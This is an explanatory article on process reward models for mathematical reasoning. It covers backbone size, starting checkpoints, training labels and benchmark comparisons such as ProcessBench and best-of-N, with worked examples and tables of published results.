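# Backbone size and starting checkpoint in process reward models

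## What is a process reward model built from, and how is it tested?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that scores each step of a solution. The solution is nearly always to a mathematics problem and is usually written by another language model. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions to one problem, to steer a model as it writes, or to reward it during training. Interest in PRMs grew after *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used one at OpenAI to pick correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 held-out competition problems.

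The generator is the model that writes the solutions, and researchers also call it the policy, particularly when it is being trained. A verifier is any model that judges solutions. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that gives a whole solution a single score, while a PRM scores each step. Most PRMs are discriminative verifiers, which output scores directly in one pass over the text. A generative verifier writes a critique before its verdict, so each judgement takes more computation.

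### A solution with a wrong step

In one problem that Lightman and colleagues showed to their human labellers, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a generator writes the following, and a PRM gives the scores on the right (invented for illustration).

| Step | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. The denominator is then 3x − 7. | 0.98 |
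| 2 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | 0.97 |
| 3 | Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7). | 0.95 |
| 4 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | 0.10 |
| 5 | So x = 7. | 0.30 |

Step 4 is wrong, because twice 7 is 14. A good ORM would give the solution one low score without showing which step is wrong, while a good PRM would give its first low score at step 4.

The algebra in step 5 is valid but starts from a false equation, so people could disagree about whether the step is "correct". *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites this ambiguity as the reason for marking only the earliest error in a solution. Lightman and colleagues also trained their PRM only on steps up to the first mistake.

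Ranking this solution against others requires combining its five step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. Here the product is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 0.03. A correct version, with 0.94 and 0.96 on its last two steps, would get about 0.81. Another common rule keeps only the lowest step score, which is 0.10 for this solution and 0.94 for the correct version.

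Multiplying step scores is known to penalize long solutions. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length, using identical step scores from a Qwen PRM with 7 billion parameters (7B). With 32 candidates per problem, the two rules selected different solutions for 121 of 500 grade-school problems and 216 of 500 competition problems. Accuracy hardly changed. Both rules gave 447 correct answers on the first set, and they gave 372 and 369 on the second. A PRM's accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when many of the selected solutions change.

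### From checkpoint to verifier

Developers build a process reward model (PRM) by fine-tuning an existing language model, the backbone, from a saved set of weights, the starting checkpoint. As the backbone reads a solution, it computes a hidden state at every token (a word or piece of a word), which is a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. An ordinary language model passes the hidden state to an output layer that predicts the next token. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced that layer with a small scoring head, made of two linear layers that produce one number. They read the score at the last token of each step.

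Later recipes vary in their details. For example, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) inserts a special token after every step and reads the hidden state at that token. The model's head has one output for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and a softmax converts them into probabilities.

A PRM can also keep the original output layer. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to predict a label token after each step (positive, negative or neutral) and used the probability of that token as the score. The baseline PRM in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) similarly uses the probability of "Yes". In either design, one pass over the solution gives all the step scores, because the hidden state at each step depends only on the problem and the steps up to that point.

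Training then pushes the scores towards the labels. With a label y of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and a score r between 0 and 1, the usual loss for a step is the cross-entropy

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

For the faulty step 4, a score of 0.10 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.90 gives a loss of about 2.30. Training adjusts the weights of both the head and the backbone to reduce this loss. Some teams, including Gadetsky and colleagues, save memory with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

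The labels come from people, from a language model prompted to judge each step, or from sampled continuations. In the third method, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label records whether it reaches the known answer. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels in a dataset called PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used continuations to avoid the cost of human labelling.

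The head is tiny compared with the backbone, so most of a PRM's mathematical ability has to come from the backbone. Before any labelling starts, a developer has to choose the backbone's size and starting checkpoint, and decide whether the verifier will have its own weights or share them with the policy. Sizes range from probes with under 10 million trainable parameters, which read the hidden states of another model, to verifiers with 72 billion parameters. The starting checkpoint can be a general model, one specialised in mathematics, or a copy of the policy.

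Published process reward models start from different checkpoints. Lightman and colleagues used the base version of GPT-4, before any training on human preferences, and first trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. Zhang and colleagues used the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, a mathematics model already tuned to follow instructions. Gadetsky and colleagues used a general 14B model from the same family.

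### "This step is correct" and "this will end well"

What a PRM's scores mean depends on whether its training labels came from people or from sampled continuations. Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated it by running eight continuations from each step. A "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and a "hard" label is 1 if any of them does.

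If two of eight continuations from the faulty step 4 correct the error and reach 14, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1, so the hard label marks a wrong step as good in the training data. A correct step gets a label of 0 if the rest of the problem is hard enough that every continuation fails. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes both kinds of false label. Both depend on the model that writes the continuations as well as on the step, and a model that is better at repairing mistakes will cause more wrong steps to be labeled as good.

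Zhang and colleagues propose reserving the name PRM for models that judge whether the current step is correct, and calling models that forecast success value models. Most of the literature uses "PRM" for both. The difference affects, for instance, how to combine the scores. If each score is a forecast of the same final result, multiplying them counts that result repeatedly, and the last forecast is already based on the whole solution. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a judging model.

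### ProcessBench: finding the first error

The most direct test of a PRM is whether it can locate a mistake. ProcessBench, built by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four sets: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as error-free. The team kept a solution only if three out of at most five annotators agreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest cases, as the team acknowledges.

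For a PRM, the predicted error is the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Some researchers fix the threshold at 0.5, and others tune it. For PRMs whose scores are not probabilities, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the threshold that gives the best result on the MATH part of the benchmark itself. That helps those models a little, so small differences between papers are somewhat suspect.

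The benchmark's summary figure, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of erroneous solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first wrong step, and the other is the share of error-free solutions that it passes. On GSM8K, the 72B PRM of Zhang and colleagues reached 78.7% and 97.9%, so

F1 = 2 × 78.7 × 97.9 / (78.7 + 97.9) = 87.3.

An ordinary average would be nearly the same, at 88.3. The harmonic mean matters more when a verifier does well on one measure and badly on the other. A 7B PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. The ordinary average of these is 49.5, while F1 is 7.7. Other papers report a true positive rate (the share of correct solutions accepted) and a true negative rate (the share of incorrect solutions rejected). The true negative rate is more lenient than ProcessBench,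 since it gives a verifier credit for rejecting an incorrect solution even if the reason is wrong.

A high ProcessBench score is weak evidence that a verifier can find errors in the output of current frontier models. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, prompted long-reasoning models as critics, which are generative verifiers, and most scored above 90 when they only had to notice that a solution contained an error. Pinpointing the step was harder, and the best scored near 80. They attribute the high scores to the solutions, which came from models without long reasoning and contain fairly elementary mistakes. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected olympiad solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and on these the 72B PRM's score for pinpointing the step fell to 37.3, from 78.3 on ProcessBench. Researchers still report ProcessBench scores, as *Learning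 Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* did in September 2026, and these allow comparisons across years of work.

### Best-of-N and guided search: getting the right answer

The other common test, best-of-N, measures the verifier's usefulness. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and only the final answer of the top-scoring solution counts. Two reference points for the result need no verifier. Majority vote (maj@N) takes the most common final answer. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is right, and it is the upper limit for best-of-N because no verifier can select an answer that the generator never produced.

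Suppose the generator tries the fraction problem eight times and answers 7 four times, 14 (the correct answer) three times, and 21 once. Majority vote returns 7 and fails. Pass@8 counts the problem as solved because at least one answer is correct. Best-of-8 succeeds only if the verifier gives its top score to one of the three solutions that end in 14.

Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks, where a single attempt was right 57.4% of the time on average. Majority vote over eight attempts, which needs no verifier, raised this to 62.5%. At least one of the eight attempts was right 72.8% of the time (pass@8), so a verifier choosing among them could beat majority vote by at most about ten points. On GSM8K the gap was only three points, so results on grade-school problems alone can hardly separate a good verifier from a mediocre one.

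A PRM can also score steps during generation. In guided search, the generator proposes several candidates for the next step and continues from the one the PRM scores highest. With eight candidates per step and the 72B PRM, Zhang and colleagues got 66.6% on the same benchmarks, about the same as the 66.5% from best-of-8 with an ORM of the same size. They suggest that always choosing the highest-scoring step partly explains the lack of improvement, because a step can be correct without leading to a solution. Scoring steps by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer may work better for search.

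### Why a good selector can be bad at finding errors

Best-of-N is an imperfect measure of error finding because flawed reasoning can still reach the right answer. Among the ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These solutions came from a deliberately mixed set of 2024 models, so the percentages are not rates for any one generator. But Zhang and colleagues had annotators check correct-answer solutions from a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and saw the same rise with difficulty.

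Best-of-N gives full credit for picking one of these flawed solutions. A verifier that misses the flaw loses nothing, and a stricter one that marks the solution down may end up with a wrong answer instead. Zhang and colleagues saw the effect when they trained the same 7B backbone on labels from different sources:

| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
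| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the PRMs in exactly opposite orders. The best-of-8 scores deserve less weight because they span only one point and all fall below majority vote, at 66.2%. The F1 scores span more than 16 points, even though the backbone is the same throughout. When two PRMs differ in both backbone and labels, the labels alone could explain the whole difference in their results.

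Some PRMs seem to have shifted from judging steps to judging answers. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, such a model behaves much like an ORM. One of the four, the 7B Math-Shepherd PRM, located the error in 13.9% of the ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step.

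## How much does accuracy improve with a larger backbone?

In most published comparisons, PRMs with larger backbones are more accurate. Above 7B the improvement is modest, and better training data has usually helped more. To measure the effect of size alone, a team has to train several backbones from one model family on the same data and test them on the same solutions. Few teams have done this, and some of them published their results only as graphs.

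### Seven sizes of Qwen2.5

In the widest comparison, *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained PRMs from seven sizes of Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters). Each PRM had the usual scoring head and cross-entropy loss. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with size among the small backbones and more slowly among the larger ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that beyond "a certain threshold" the gain in accuracy is small relative to the extra computation.

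Chen and colleagues plot accuracy against size. Their discussion of the curve gives its direction and rough shape, but not accuracy figures or the size at which it flattens. A developer can't learn from it how many points less accurate a 7B PRM is than a 72B one.

The shape is also hard to interpret without the underlying values, because returns in this sweep could be diminishing per doubling of the backbone or only per parameter. If every doubling added exactly two points, returns per parameter would still fall steeply. Going from 0.5B to 1B would gain two points for half a billion extra parameters, while going from 36B to 72B would gain the same two points for 36 billion.

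Training length may matter too. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy stay flat early in training, jump suddenly, and then rise gradually. If accuracy jumps at different times for models of different sizes, stopping them all after the same number of steps could exaggerate or hide the differences between them.

### From 7B to 72B on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed numbers for discriminative PRMs. They trained their 7B and 72B models with the same recipe. The table gives F1 and the two accuracies used to calculate it, as percentages, for each part of ProcessBench.

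| Subset | Errors found, 7B | Errors found, 72B | Correct accepted, 7B | Correct accepted, 72B | F1, 7B | F1, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0 | 78.7 | 96.4 | 97.9 | 82.4 | 87.3 |
| MATH | 68.0 | 74.2 | 90.4 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.7 | 67.9 | 85.5 | 82.0 | 67.5 | 74.3 |
| Omni-MATH | 55.2 | 64.8 | 83.0 | 78.8 | 66.3 | 71.1 |
| Average | | | | | 73.5 | 78.3 |

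Increasing the backbone from 7B to 72B parameters raised average F1 by 4.8 points. On the three harder subsets, all of the net gain came from finding more errors, with the largest improvement, 12.2 points, on OlympiadBench. The 72B model was worse at recognising correct solutions on those subsets. On Omni-MATH, it rejected 21.2% of correct solutions, against 17.0% for the 7B model.

Strictness may therefore explain part of the difference. Raising the threshold makes any PRM flag more steps, so it catches more errors but also rejects more correct solutions. Strictness can't explain the whole difference, because on GSM8K the larger model did better on both measures. But Zhang and colleagues report only one threshold setting for each model, so it is unclear how much of the gap a stricter 7B model could close.

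The drops on correct solutions could also be partly due to chance. The three harder subsets have 1,000 solutions each, only some of them correct, so the sampling error on an acceptance rate near 80% is at least 1.3 points. The 2.2-point drop on MATH might be noise, but chance is a less likely explanation for drops on all three subsets that increase with difficulty.

The larger model's advantage is clearer on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7B model located the error in 53.9% of these and the 72B model in 58.1%. Both figures are unweighted averages over the four subsets, so the seven such solutions from GSM8K count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The 7B model caught three of those seven errors and the 72B model caught two.

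When every solution is weighted equally, the 72B model's gain over the 7B model is ten points, compared with four in the published averages. The percentages for each subset imply that the 7B model caught 290 of the 521 flawed solutions (55.7%) and the 72B model caught 342 (65.6%). A developer who cares about sound reasoning as well as right answers therefore has more reason to pay for the larger model than the headline F1 suggests. The case is weaker for picking answers, since the two PRMs are less than two points apart in best-of-8.

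### Below 7B

Increasing backbone size seems to improve accuracy more when the backbone is small. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests a PRM that estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid derivation and the probability that it repairs a broken one. The PRM carries the result forward from step to step. With the training data held fixed, its accuracy rose with every increase in backbone size from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B in all four tests (ProcessBench, best-of-N, guided search and reinforcement learning).

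The paper shows the sweep only as a graph, but it gives numbers for guided search with 1.7B and 4B backbones. The generator was always Qwen3-1.7B. At each step, the search extended each of four partial solutions in 4, 8 or 12 ways and kept the four that the PRM scored highest. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over those three settings, for PRMs trained on different kinds of labels. The Gaokao problems come from China's university entrance examination.

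| Training signal | MATH-500, 1.7B | MATH-500, 4B | Gaokao, 1.7B | Gaokao, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 54.6 | 61.2 | 46.0 | 52.9 |
| Correctness of the final answer | 68.6 | 74.4 | 57.0 | 63.2 |
| Both | 65.3 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 62.4 |
| Both, predicting where the first error occurs | 63.9 | 68.9 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Both, with break and repair probabilities | 69.8 | 78.1 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
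| Both, plus the PRM's own confident guesses as labels | 65.9 | 66.1 | 53.5 | 53.2 |

Most of the methods gained five to ten points on MATH-500 from a backbone 2.4 times as large. The method that used its own predictions as labels gained nothing on either set, which suggests that extra capacity helps little when the training targets are poor. It scored only 2.1 on ProcessBench with a 4B backbone.

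The training signal mattered more than backbone size here. At 1.7B, switching from step labels alone to the break-and-repair method added 15 points on MATH-500. Increasing the backbone from 1.7B to 4B added fewer than seven points when training used step labels alone. The best 1.7B PRM beat the 4B PRM trained on step labels alone by almost nine points.

Zhang and colleagues tested two Skywork PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math. The 1.5B version scored 36.4 on ProcessBench and the 7B version scored 42.1. Most of that gain came from easy problems. F1 rose by 11.8 points on GSM8K but by only 1.8 on Omni-MATH, where both models scored poorly (19.2 and 21.0).

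This is nearly the reverse of the pattern between 7B and 72B, where scores rose most on OlympiadBench. The Skywork models probably had weaker labels for hard problems. Other 7B PRMs did far better on the same solutions, so backbone size can't have been what limited the Skywork models.

### Outside mathematics

A larger PRM may not help on tasks for which it had no step labels. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained PRMs with 9B and about 32B parameters from Zhipu AI's GLM models. The training data covered mathematics, programming and general conversation, but only the mathematics had step labels, which were made from sampled continuations. The rest had one label per response.

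In best-of-N tests on MATH-500, the 32B PRM selected better answers than the 9B one, and both beat ORMs of their own size. This held for solutions from two generators, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct.

The 9B PRM did worse than the ORM on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The 32B PRM showed the opposite pattern. The 9B PRM was so unreliable on GPQA that considering more candidates hardly helped. Hou and colleagues attribute this to the missing step labels and recommend collecting them for every task the PRM will judge. They published the PRM results as graphs, so the gain on MATH-500 is hard to state precisely.

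### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Generative verifiers offer further evidence. It carries over to discriminative PRMs only loosely, because a larger model can both judge better and write better.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. It trained Google's Gemma models at 2B, 7B and 9B on grade-school problems and tested them on harder competition problems. Accuracy rose with size for both generative and discriminative verifiers, and the generative ones were better at every size. All of them judged whole solutions rather than steps. The 9B model came from a newer generation, Gemma 2, so the step from 7B to 9B combines larger size with other improvements.

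A more recent comparison has a similar flaw. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a verifier that checks solutions over several rounds and can run Python code. When choosing among 128 candidate solutions on MATH-500, it reached 62.2% with Qwen3-0.6B, 68.0% with 1.7B and 79.0% with 4B. These are reported as results without training, but the 4B figures are identical to those of the fully trained model, so only the increase of about six points from 0.6B to 1.7B is a safe estimate of the effect of size.

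*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest comparison of generative reward models. It collected step labels for 10,634 written proofs with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. A language model wrote each proof in ordinary language, along with a formal version of every step, and Lean tested the formal steps. *LeanPRM* then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 4B and 8B parameters, using the same recipe and 500 updates for each.

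The table shows each model's score before and after that training. LeanPRM-Bench counts the proofs on which every step label is right, and PRMBench counts the cases where the verifier finds the first error. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. ProcessBench uses F1.

| Benchmark | 0.6B before | 0.6B after | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after |
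|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 22.7 | 54.0 | 48.2 | 74.7 | 45.7 | 75.0 |
| Hard2Verify | 3.6 | 61.8 | 37.1 | 72.8 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| ProcessBench | 3.2 | 34.9 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| PRMBench | 3.5 | 27.7 | 42.5 | 47.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 48.4 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 66.4 | 58.4 | 67.2 |

After training, the 0.6B model scored 8 to 40 points below the 4B model on every benchmark. Doubling the size from 4B to 8B made much less difference. The 4B and 8B models were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, while the 8B model scored 4.4 points higher on ProcessBench and 6.1 points lower on Hard2Verify.

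Formatting accounts for some of these gaps. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't read the labels in it. The untrained 0.6B model produced readable labels for fewer than one proof in five on three of the benchmarks, which is why it could score 3.6 on a measure where random guessing gives 50. Even after training, the 8B model gave unreadable answers for 9% of the Hard2Verify proofs, against 2% for the 4B model. On readable answers alone, the two models scored within half a point of each other. Discriminative PRMs don't have this problem, because their output is always a number.

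### Size compared with data and reasoning

The choice of training data can outweigh a tenfold difference in size. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B backbone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on several datasets. With about 440,000 samples from Math-Shepherd, it scored 28.9 on ProcessBench. Their final 7B model, trained only on solutions where the continuations and a judging model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on the location of the first error, scored 73.5. That 44.6-point gain is about nine times the 4.8 points they gained by moving to a 72B backbone.

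That comparison overstates the benefit of the labels, since the two datasets also differ in problems, solutions and size. The paper's cleaner comparison used the same 860,000 solutions, labelled once from continuations and once by the judging model. The judging model's labels gave an F1 only 6.4 points higher, slightly more than the gain from the larger backbone.

The starting level also matters. The gain from 73.5 to 78.3 closes 18% of the remaining distance to a perfect score, while the judging model's gain, from 40.1 to 46.5, closes 11%. The evidence therefore supports improving the whole dataset before moving to a larger backbone, but it doesn't show that label source alone matters more than size.

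A large backbone also can't make up for missing step labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a 72B ORM on ProcessBench by scoring each solution step by step, and it reached only 38.9. Their 7B PRM trained on labels from continuations, the weakest of the three sources they compared, did slightly better.

Training data has a similar effect on generative verifiers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the same recipe on the human labels of PRM800K, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, while their 8B model, trained on the Lean labels, scored 79.3. On LeanPRM-Bench, the 4B model scored higher with Lean labels (74.7) than with human labels (60.3). On both benchmarks, training on data that resembled the test improved the score more than doubling the backbone did.

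Reasoning before the verdict has an even larger effect. An untrained Qwen3-8B that reasons first scored 79.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 72B PRM and 18 points above Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2 when Zhang and colleagues prompted it as a judge.

Qwen3 is a newer generation than the other model and was also trained in long reasoning. Results with Qwen3-4B suggest that the reasoning accounts for more of the difference. Trained as a discriminative PRM on a fifth of PRM800K, Qwen3-4B scored 56.6, almost the same as the 56.5 that the older 7B backbone reached with the whole dataset. Without that training, Qwen3-4B scored 74.3 when it reasoned first. The newer generation may have helped the discriminative PRM do as well as the older one with fewer parameters and labels, but it still scored far below the version that reasoned. This comparison is rough because it spans two papers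 with different prompts and training.

Reasoning requires extra computation, however. The computation for a judgement is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model reads or writes. For a 500-token solution, a 72B PRM that reads it once needs about as much computation as an 8B model that reads it and then writes 4,000 tokens. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues allowed their verifiers up to 6,656 tokens per response in training. An 8B reasoning verifier needs far less memory than a 72B PRM, but it may not use less computation, and it will usually be slower because it writes its tokens one after another.

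### What else changes with size

Comparisons between papers are a poor guide to the effect of backbone size. On ProcessBench, the 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues scored 73.5, while a 14B verifier from *ScalePRM* (2025) scored 67.5 and two 8B PRMs from another team scored below 30. Even within a single study, several other factors can be mistaken for an effect of size.

A verifier's accuracy also depends on the model that labels its training data. Developers with the computing power to train a large verifier can often run a large labelling model too, so the two tend to grow together. *ScalePRM* gives an idea of how much the labelling model matters, because its generative verifiers were all 14B. The verifier scored 67.5 with labels from a 32B model and 65.1 with labels from a 14B model. In both cases, the labelling model checked every step several times and the team combined the verdicts.

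Repeated checking improved the verifier's score slightly more than using a larger labelling model did. When the 32B model checked each solution only once, the 14B verifier's score fell to 63.9, lower than when the 14B model checked each solution repeatedly. A difference of two or three points between a small and a large verifier could therefore come entirely from how their labels were made.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training both sizes on labels that the same 72B judge had filtered. But their 7B model then benefited from a 72B model's judgement. A team without access to a large model might see a wider gap between the sizes, because its small verifier would have to learn from worse labels.

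The same model's score can also vary between evaluations. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* retested the 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues on ProcessBench and got 70.5 instead of 73.5. Nearly all of the difference came from the MATH subset, where the model scored 67.3 instead of 77.6. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a different threshold is one possible cause. Three points is more than half of the apparent gain from 7B to 72B, so scores for the two sizes should come from the same evaluation.

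Saturation can also hide the effect of size. On ProcessBench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' 4B verifier with human labels scored 83.0. Three Claude models, prompted with the same instructions, scored between 84.5 and 84.9, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. On the more difficult Hard2Verify, the same 4B verifier scored 63.1 and the four commercial models scored between 81.0 and 86.0. With a 4B model already within two points of Claude Opus 5, ProcessBench scores reveal little about how much a larger backbone would help. Discriminative PRMs can still improve somewhat on ProcessBench, but they are approaching the range where the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models.

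Few studies report how much their results vary between runs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran each verifier three times with different random seeds. On ProcessBench, the standard deviation was at most half a point for the 4B and 8B models, whether or not they had been trained on the Lean labels, but on Hard2Verify it reached 4.5 points for the 4B model without that training. Each verifier's weights were the same in all three runs, so these figures reflect randomness in generating verdicts, not in training. A discriminative PRM doesn't generate its verdicts by sampling, so measuring its variation would require training each size several times. Without that, a gap of one or two points between sizes is weak evidence that size made the difference.

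### Is there a scaling law?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size. Laws for pretraining language models often have the form

L(N) = E + A / N^α,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, E is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and A and α describe how quickly the rest shrinks. With such a law for PRMs, a developer could train a few small verifiers and predict whether a 72B one would be worth the cost.

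PRMs do not seem to have a published scaling law of this kind. Hou and colleagues cite earlier scaling laws for reward models, but those came from a synthetic setting and concerned what happens when a model optimises too hard against its reward. The formula has three unknowns, so fitting it requires at least three model sizes, and checking the fit requires more. Chen and colleagues trained seven sizes, which would be enough if the values behind their graph were available.

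The published numbers allow a cruder calculation, which divides each gain by the number of doublings in size.

| Verifier | Sizes | Measure | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRMs | 1.5B to 7B | ProcessBench F1 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B to 72B | ProcessBench F1 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Break-and-repair PRM | 1.7B to 4B | Guided search, MATH-500 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
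| *LeanPRM* (generative) | 0.6B to 4B | LeanPRM-Bench | 20.7 | 7.6 |
| *LeanPRM* (generative) | 4B to 8B | LeanPRM-Bench | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *LeanPRM* (generative) | 4B to 8B | ProcessBench F1 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Accuracy gains per doubling of backbone size range from 0.3 to 7.6 points. They are mostly larger at small sizes, which fits the curve Chen and colleagues describe. But the same two *LeanPRM* verifiers differ by 0.3 points on one benchmark and 4.4 on another, so no single rate would predict how much a larger backbone improves accuracy.

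F1 is also awkward to fit with a scaling law because it can't exceed 100, depends on the threshold, and gives no credit for flagging a step next to the right one. Cross-entropy loss on held-out step labels has none of these problems and would probably change more smoothly with size. The loss would still depend on how the labels were made, so a law fitted to human judgements might not hold for labels derived from continuations.

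## How small can a useful verifier be?

Verifiers with about a billion parameters can choose better answers than majority vote, and one with 396 million came close to the much larger models that labelled its training data. Most of these successes rely on something a plain PRM lacks, such as written reasoning, a code interpreter, or training problems drawn from the test benchmark. The small PRMs that only output scores have done badly on hard problems, though their labels may be as much the cause as their size.

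### Distillation step by step

Most small verifiers learn by distillation, which means training on the judgements of a larger verifier. The larger verifier labels the steps of many solutions, a filter removes labels that are probably wrong, and the developer trains the small model on the rest. The developer then compares the two models' errors on new solutions.

In the fraction problem, step 4 wrongly expanded 2(3x − 7) to 6x − 7. If the teacher scores that step 0.10 and the small model scores it 0.60, the small model has made an error that the teacher did not. If both score it 0.90, the small model probably learned the error from the teacher's labels, and a larger backbone trained on the same labels might make it too.

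Lightman and colleagues used distillation in 2023 because human labels were too expensive for the experiments they wanted to run. Their GPT-4-based PRM labelled solutions for base models pretrained with about 200 times less computation than GPT-4. The difference in parameters was probably much smaller. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so if both were reduced by the same factor, the small models had about 14 times fewer parameters.

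The large PRM slightly overrated steps, so the team counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The team trained small verifiers on the same solutions, each using one of three kinds of label: the large PRM's step labels, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. In best-of-500 tests, the step labels produced the best verifier at every amount of training data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, probably because they marked solutions wrong when bad reasoning led to the right answer.

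Choosing which solutions to label also helped. A small PRM, trained on one solution per problem, ranked 1,000 solutions to each problem. The team filled 80% of the new training set with the wrong-answer solutions that this PRM rated most highly. They estimated that this made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

These experiments compared small verifiers with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy a small model loses relative to its teacher. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) give figures for a much smaller student. They distilled the 7B PRM of Zhang and colleagues into Llama-3.2-1B, using 7,500 problems from the MATH training set. The same 1B model generated 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem.

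The distilled PRM chose the right answer for 47.4% of the 500 problems, against 45.8% for majority vote, a difference of eight problems. The selection rule added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so a verifier that gave every solution the same score would have matched majority vote, and the PRM's scores contributed only the extra 1.6 points.

### Better labels

The more successful small verifiers may have done better because they had better labels. The cleanest test is to change the labels while keeping the small model and the solutions the same.

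*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 reward models and prompted judges, most with 7B to 72B parameters. Weaver is an outcome verifier, not a PRM.

Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, but it has correct answers for only 1% of the data. It estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and two verifiers have accuracies a and b on correct and incorrect solutions alike. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

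ab + (1 − a)(1 − b),

and doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose that verifiers A and B agree on 74% of solutions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time. B and C are right 80% and 70% of the time. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations for all its verifiers. The weak point is the assumption that verifiers err independently, because verifiers that share mistakes will look more accurate than they are.

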